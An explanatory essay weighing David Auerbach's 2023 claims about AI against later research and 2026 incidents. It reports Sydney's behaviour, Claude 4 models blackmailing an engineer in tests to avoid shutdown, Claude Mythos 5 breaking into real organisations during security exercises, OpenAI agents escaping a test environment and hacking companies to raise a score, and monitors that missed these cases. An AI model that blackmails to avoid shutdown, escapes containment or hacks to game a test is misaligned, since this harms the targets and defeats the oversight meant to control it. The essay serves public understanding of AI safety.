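In February 2023, Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, talked with Bing's chatbot, Sydney, for about two hours. The conversation made Sydney notorious. Roose asked it about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of the personality that people hide, and it responded with fantasies that included obtaining nuclear codes. Later it said it loved Roose and urged him to leave his wife.

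Auerbach thought none of this revealed anything inside the machine. He told Koetsier that chatbots reflect "the collective dreams and nightmares" of what people have fed into them, and that someone who asks for scary AI material will get it. He argued that Sydney could not have produced its nuclear fantasies if people had not already written so many stories about AI taking over.

The explanation works well for those fantasies, since Roose had asked for something dark and there is a lot of fiction to draw on. It works less well for the declarations of love. Roose hadn't asked for them, and the chatbot kept returning to the subject even though he tried several times to change it. Auerbach could answer that the conversation had already become an emotional drama and the model continued it. But if anything earlier in a conversation can count as a cue, it is hard to imagine a chatbot reply that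 would prove him wrong.

ChatGPT had learned from much the same kind of human writing and rarely behaved like this, so Microsoft's own choices must have mattered too. The company soon limited conversations to five exchanges, another blunt measure that greatly reduced the opportunity for such episodes but didn't correct whatever caused them.

### Experiments on stories about AI

In Auerbach's feedback loop, articles about frightening chatbots help train later chatbots. The loop works only if text about AI changes how a model behaves, which researchers have since tested.

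Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. One learned from ordinary web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI using a list of blocked terms that flagged about 9% of the documents. The other two learned from ordinary web text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved either badly or well. The invented documents included news articles, research papers, science fiction and film summaries.

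The researchers then had each model act as an AI assistant in 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions. In one situation, the assistant is designing its successor and can either follow the developers' goals or secretly make the new system loyal to itself. The second action is "misaligned", meaning that it goes against what the people responsible for the system want. The invented documents covered situations similar to 2,671 of these, and the researchers held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect carried over to them.

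| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with similar documents | Misaligned choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The first two rows are the most relevant to Auerbach because their comparison involves what people really wrote about AI. Removing that writing made the model choose the misaligned action less often on both sets of questions. This supports his general claim that human writing about AI influences how AI behaves. It doesn't show that frightening stories in particular were responsible, since the filter also removed most other discussion of AI.

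The third row shows that frightening material had a weak effect when tested directly. Around seven million documents about misbehaving AI raised the rate by six points on closely related questions and not at all on the others. Each question had two options, so random guessing would give 50%, and the change might mean only that the model became less sure of the better answer. All the articles ever written about Sydney would make up a far smaller share of a model's training data than these documents did.

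Tice and colleagues next gave all four models the same further training as assistants. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on examples of well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI also ended up better than the ordinary-text model, which Auerbach's theory would not predict. The researchers suggest that earlier exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away.

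A larger test gives him less support. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, OpenAI researchers trained a model about the size of the company's o4-mini on 230,000 of the same documents, using either the good examples or the bad ones. They then trained it to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training that might hide the effect. On multiple-choice questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the good examples still helped and the bad ones still hurt, but by less. In more realistic conversations, the two versions mostly scored alike, and both did as well as or better than a model trained on neither set. The three models did not differ significantly overall when they had to carry out tasks. OpenAI suggests that the documents may simply have made the subject of misbehaviour more prominent to the model, whether the AI they described behaved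 well or badly.

The stories don't have to be about machines, either. *Story Imprinting*, a paper from September 2026, describes training models on 6,000 stories about human characters. In one experiment, helpful characters talked about bees after a certain trigger, and dismissive characters talked about crows. The researchers could then tell which kind of character the assistant had learned from by how it reacted to the trigger. They found that assistants absorb traits from the characters they resemble. That fits Auerbach's idea that chatbots reflect people, but it means tales of murderous computers are only one influence among many.

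The closest modern parallel to Sydney is Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute the behavior to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat and did not cover situations where the model could act. They think the model then treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on expectations it had "most likely" picked up from science fiction. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

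This is very close to what Auerbach said about Sydney, and it comes from people who could experiment on the model. Their remedy is harder to reconcile with his views. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, along with fictional stories of AI behaving admirably, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Training on examples of Claude advising people on ethical dilemmas reduced misbehaviour almost to zero across a set of similar tests. If control over AI had passed to the people who wrote its training data, as Auerbach argued, Anthropic regained some of that control by writing more of the data itself.

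## His forecasts and his view of AI risk

Auerbach worried more about how AI output could shape what people believe than about extinction. He told The Free Press that some critics feared "actual existential risk", while he was closer to those who expected people to use the technology to "manipulate discourse and further confuse reality". He objected to AI connected to meganets, but not to contained uses such as chess or voice recognition.

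Auerbach told Koetsier that such networks were already dividing people into "narrative bunkers", online communities whose members reinforce shared assumptions until outsiders find them hard to understand. AI could cheaply make this worse. Auerbach gave the example of a cult leader who trains a chatbot on material chosen to attract recruits, and he saw no way to keep the technology from anyone who wanted it. But he thought the bunkers might reduce conflict, because their members would ignore one another. Koetsier was less hopeful, because people from different bunkers still share the physical world, and some places have a lot of guns.

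### Nuclear weapons

The Free Press interviewer asked about Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a computer's warning of five incoming American missiles was false. Auerbach doubted that anyone would soon put an AI in "unmoderated control" of nuclear weapons. He worried more that an AI would misrepresent reality so badly that a person would decide to launch the weapons.

Petrov's case fits that worry well. The computer falsely reported an attack, and Petrov had to decide whether to believe it. He had some reasons for doubt that didn't come from the computer. For example, a real first strike would probably have involved far more than the five missiles reported. A human veto is a much weaker safeguard if everything the human knows about the situation comes through the same software.

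But Auerbach's reassurance about launches applies only to control that someone deliberately gives an AI. It assumes that people decide what an AI can access, and that assumption proved false several times in 2026.

### The break-ins of 2026

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which versions of Claude got into the computer systems of real organisations. All four happened during security exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden data. The testers told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the test environment had left them connected. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

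Auerbach told Koetsier that seeing chatbots as autonomous entities was tempting but wrong. He saw them as reflections of their human input, which poorly describes what the model Claude Mythos 5 did. When one way of registering an account failed, it found another. It then published harmful code in a public software library, and used login details from a computer that had installed the code to get into a security company's database. Human writing presumably supplied most of the knowledge this took. But the model kept to one aim for hours and replaced each step that failed, which is much of what people ordinarily mean by agency, whether or not the system has any inner experience.

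Auerbach could reply that the testers had cued all of it, because they asked for a break-in and told the model it was in a simulation. Anthropic ran something close to a test of this. Its researchers edited the evidence Mythos 5 had seen and restarted it from various points in the record. Clearer signs that the target was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but didn't meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of the model single outputs from the incident, without the earlier work, and these copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Being in the middle of the task seems to have biased how the model read the evidence. Auerbach could still call the whole task a cue, but that argument has the same weakness here as it did with Sydney's declarations of love.

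Other versions of Claude behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed it was part of the exercise, but it attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Like the difference between Sydney and ChatGPT, this one probably comes from the developer's choices, in this case Anthropic's later training. Anthropic found no single cause, but it found that adding more training exercises on alignment reduced the biased reasoning.

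As far as anyone can tell, Auerbach was right that the machines had no hidden goals. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to conceal anything. It also believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. This fits his warning about connecting AI to networks only loosely, because he had in mind feedback among millions of users, and here a single model worked alone.

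Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In July OpenAI revealed that its own agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies to score higher on a security test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The OpenAI case is the hardest to reconcile with Auerbach's answer about nuclear weapons. Military systems are presumably much better protected than a laboratory's test environment, but OpenAI's agents got out even though the company had not put them in control of anything outside the test.

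### The pause letter and the pauses

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called for a public and verifiable pause in training of at least six months, which governments should impose if the companies didn't act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, subject to outside audit, that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on AI output, liability for harm and public money for safety research. More than 27,000 people had signed it by early May.

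Auerbach told The Free Press that the letter showed how uncomfortable even people in the field had become, but he thought they were mainly buying time. He asked what anyone would do in six months to make things better, and few of the proposals looked feasible to him in that period. His objection really applies only to the safety rules. Regulators and liability law do usually take years, but the signatories had asked for those "in parallel" with the pause and had set six months as a minimum.

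He had a better point about the signatories' demand that developers build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. Auerbach said nobody knew what such confidence was or how to tell when they had reached it. He predicted that they never would, "and we're going to lie to ourselves that we have." The Future of Life Institute's text does require more confidence for systems with larger potential effects, but it gives no way to measure it. The phrase about reasonable doubt comes from criminal law, where a jury decides the question, and AI had no equivalent body.

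Auerbach and the signatories were closer than this suggests. Like him, the signatories asked whether machines should "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth". They also described AI systems that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control, much as Auerbach had described Facebook.

No major laboratory paused in 2023, and the pauses that came in 2026 followed accidents. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the July break-in had forced the company to pause training, Axios reports. In August OpenAI held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company explained in November that it had again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models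 from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

These pauses partly answer Auerbach's question about what anyone would do with the time. OpenAI had a specific fault to work on, and a few weeks can be useful for that. It is much harder to say what would end a pause meant to produce general confidence in a technology. OpenAI also paused alone and on its own terms, whereas the 2023 signatories wanted all the important developers to stop together.

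The open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, avoids some of his criticism by asking for less. More than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories asked the American government to help build, in advance, the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The blogger thezvi argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that without this groundwork, it will be too late to coordinate or people will have to use much worse means. OpenAI endorsed the effort.

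Deciding when to use such tools is a separate problem. OpenAI promised in a policy statement to work for international standards on "when and how development should slow or stop", so those standards evidently did not exist yet. Governments were also moving slowly. On 30 November a British MP asked whether ministers had talked to the United States about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model, and about proposals to let the American government halt development temporarily. The reply, in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), described general talks on AI safety but did not mention the pause or the proposals.

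Anthropic's experience gives some support to Auerbach's prediction about self-deception. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its first report on the break-ins, treated them as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that their targets were simulated. Anthropic later had to withdraw part of that explanation. By September it had decided that this reasoning was biased and that it should not have made such strong claims from what the models wrote. Its audits before release had also failed to warn it of misalignment this severe. Still, Anthropic published the correction itself within weeks, which is better than Auerbach expected of anyone.

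### Who audits the laboratories

Auerbach's doubts about transparency had a lot to do with scale. He told IT World Canada that AI systems had grown so large that the question was "who's got time to watch the watchmen?"

Software now does some of the monitoring, but somebody has to check the software too. After the break-ins, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, which was more than people could have read. But an earlier AI search had missed the fourth incident, which dated from January and came to light only in August. Anthropic also tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's argument that the target was simulated.

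Laboratories have also begun to give outsiders access. In October Anthropic started giving employee-like access to staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. Six METR employees received company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), though Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

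Anthropic soon used that power to redact most of the evidence that METR's evaluators had found most informative, according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though they could freely share their main conclusions about risk. The assessment adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both the evaluators and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it. So even people with unusually good access had trouble working out what was happening, which is close to what Auerbach had said about systems too large to understand.

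Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked for the full text, but Anthropic refused. Its head for the UK and Ireland, White (2026), wrote on 4 December that the missing material could speed up other developers, and accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, pointing out that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish something but doesn't prevent a company from showing it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December.

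Some critics doubt that METR can act as a check at all. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, which can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The complaint about authority is the most serious, because more staff and stricter rules on conflicts of interest wouldn't fix it. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic also declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute for testing.

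Auerbach was too pessimistic about whether laboratories would admit auditors. He was more accurate about what the public would get from the audits. For now, it gets conclusions that it has to take on trust.

### Work, companions and content

His forecasts about everyday life are easier to check, although most had no date. One that did was his 2023 forecast that the new systems would be deployed slowly for about a year. Chatbots spread very fast, but businesses were slower to build AI into their work. In early 2024 only about 5% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they were using AI to produce goods or services. If anything, the slow period lasted longer than he expected. OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that computers had passed the popular idea of the Turing test, which is whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, and yet "not much about the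 world changed".

He also expected people to supply the reasoning when they worked with AI. That held for a while, but by May 2026 the unit distance proof was a clear exception, and the models in Anthropic's exercises worked for many hours without anyone stepping in. According to White, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI in the research. People still choose many of the problems and specify the tasks, so his forecast has held up better for that work than for solving the problems.

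Auerbach was plainly right about companion chatbots. Replika, an app that offers users an artificial friend or partner, had removed its sexual conversations shortly before he spoke to Koetsier, and some users felt traumatised and abandoned. He saw "absolutely no limit to how attached humans can get", and recalled how fond people had become of Tamagotchis, the crude virtual pets of the 1990s. He told The Free Press that people become attached because emotional satisfaction is hard to get from another person. If an AI provides it more reliably, he said, the user only has to forget that it isn't real.

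Something similar happened on a larger scale in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced the model GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Many users protested, some as though they had lost a friend, and the company soon restored the old model for paying customers. In a survey that year by Common Sense Media, an American charity, 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion at least once, and about a third found talking to one at least as satisfying as talking to friends. Auerbach was less accurate in saying that nobody would ban such products. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority had already ordered Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of the risks to children.

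His expectation of cheap, mass-produced content also came true quickly. Graphite, a marketing firm, estimated in 2025 that by late 2024 AI was writing about half of the new English-language articles in a large sample of web pages. The estimate depends on detection software, which makes mistakes. Graphite also found that AI-written articles were much less common in Google's search results, so they may make up a smaller share of what people read.

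Auerbach predicted that within ten years, by 2033, nobody would be able to tell AI-generated video from real video. He also told The Free Press to expect new Humphrey Bogart films and Jimi Hendrix albums. By the end of 2025, Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 could already make short clips with matching sound that were realistic enough to fool many viewers. A convincing full-length film is much harder to make than a short clip, but his ten-year forecast now looks cautious.
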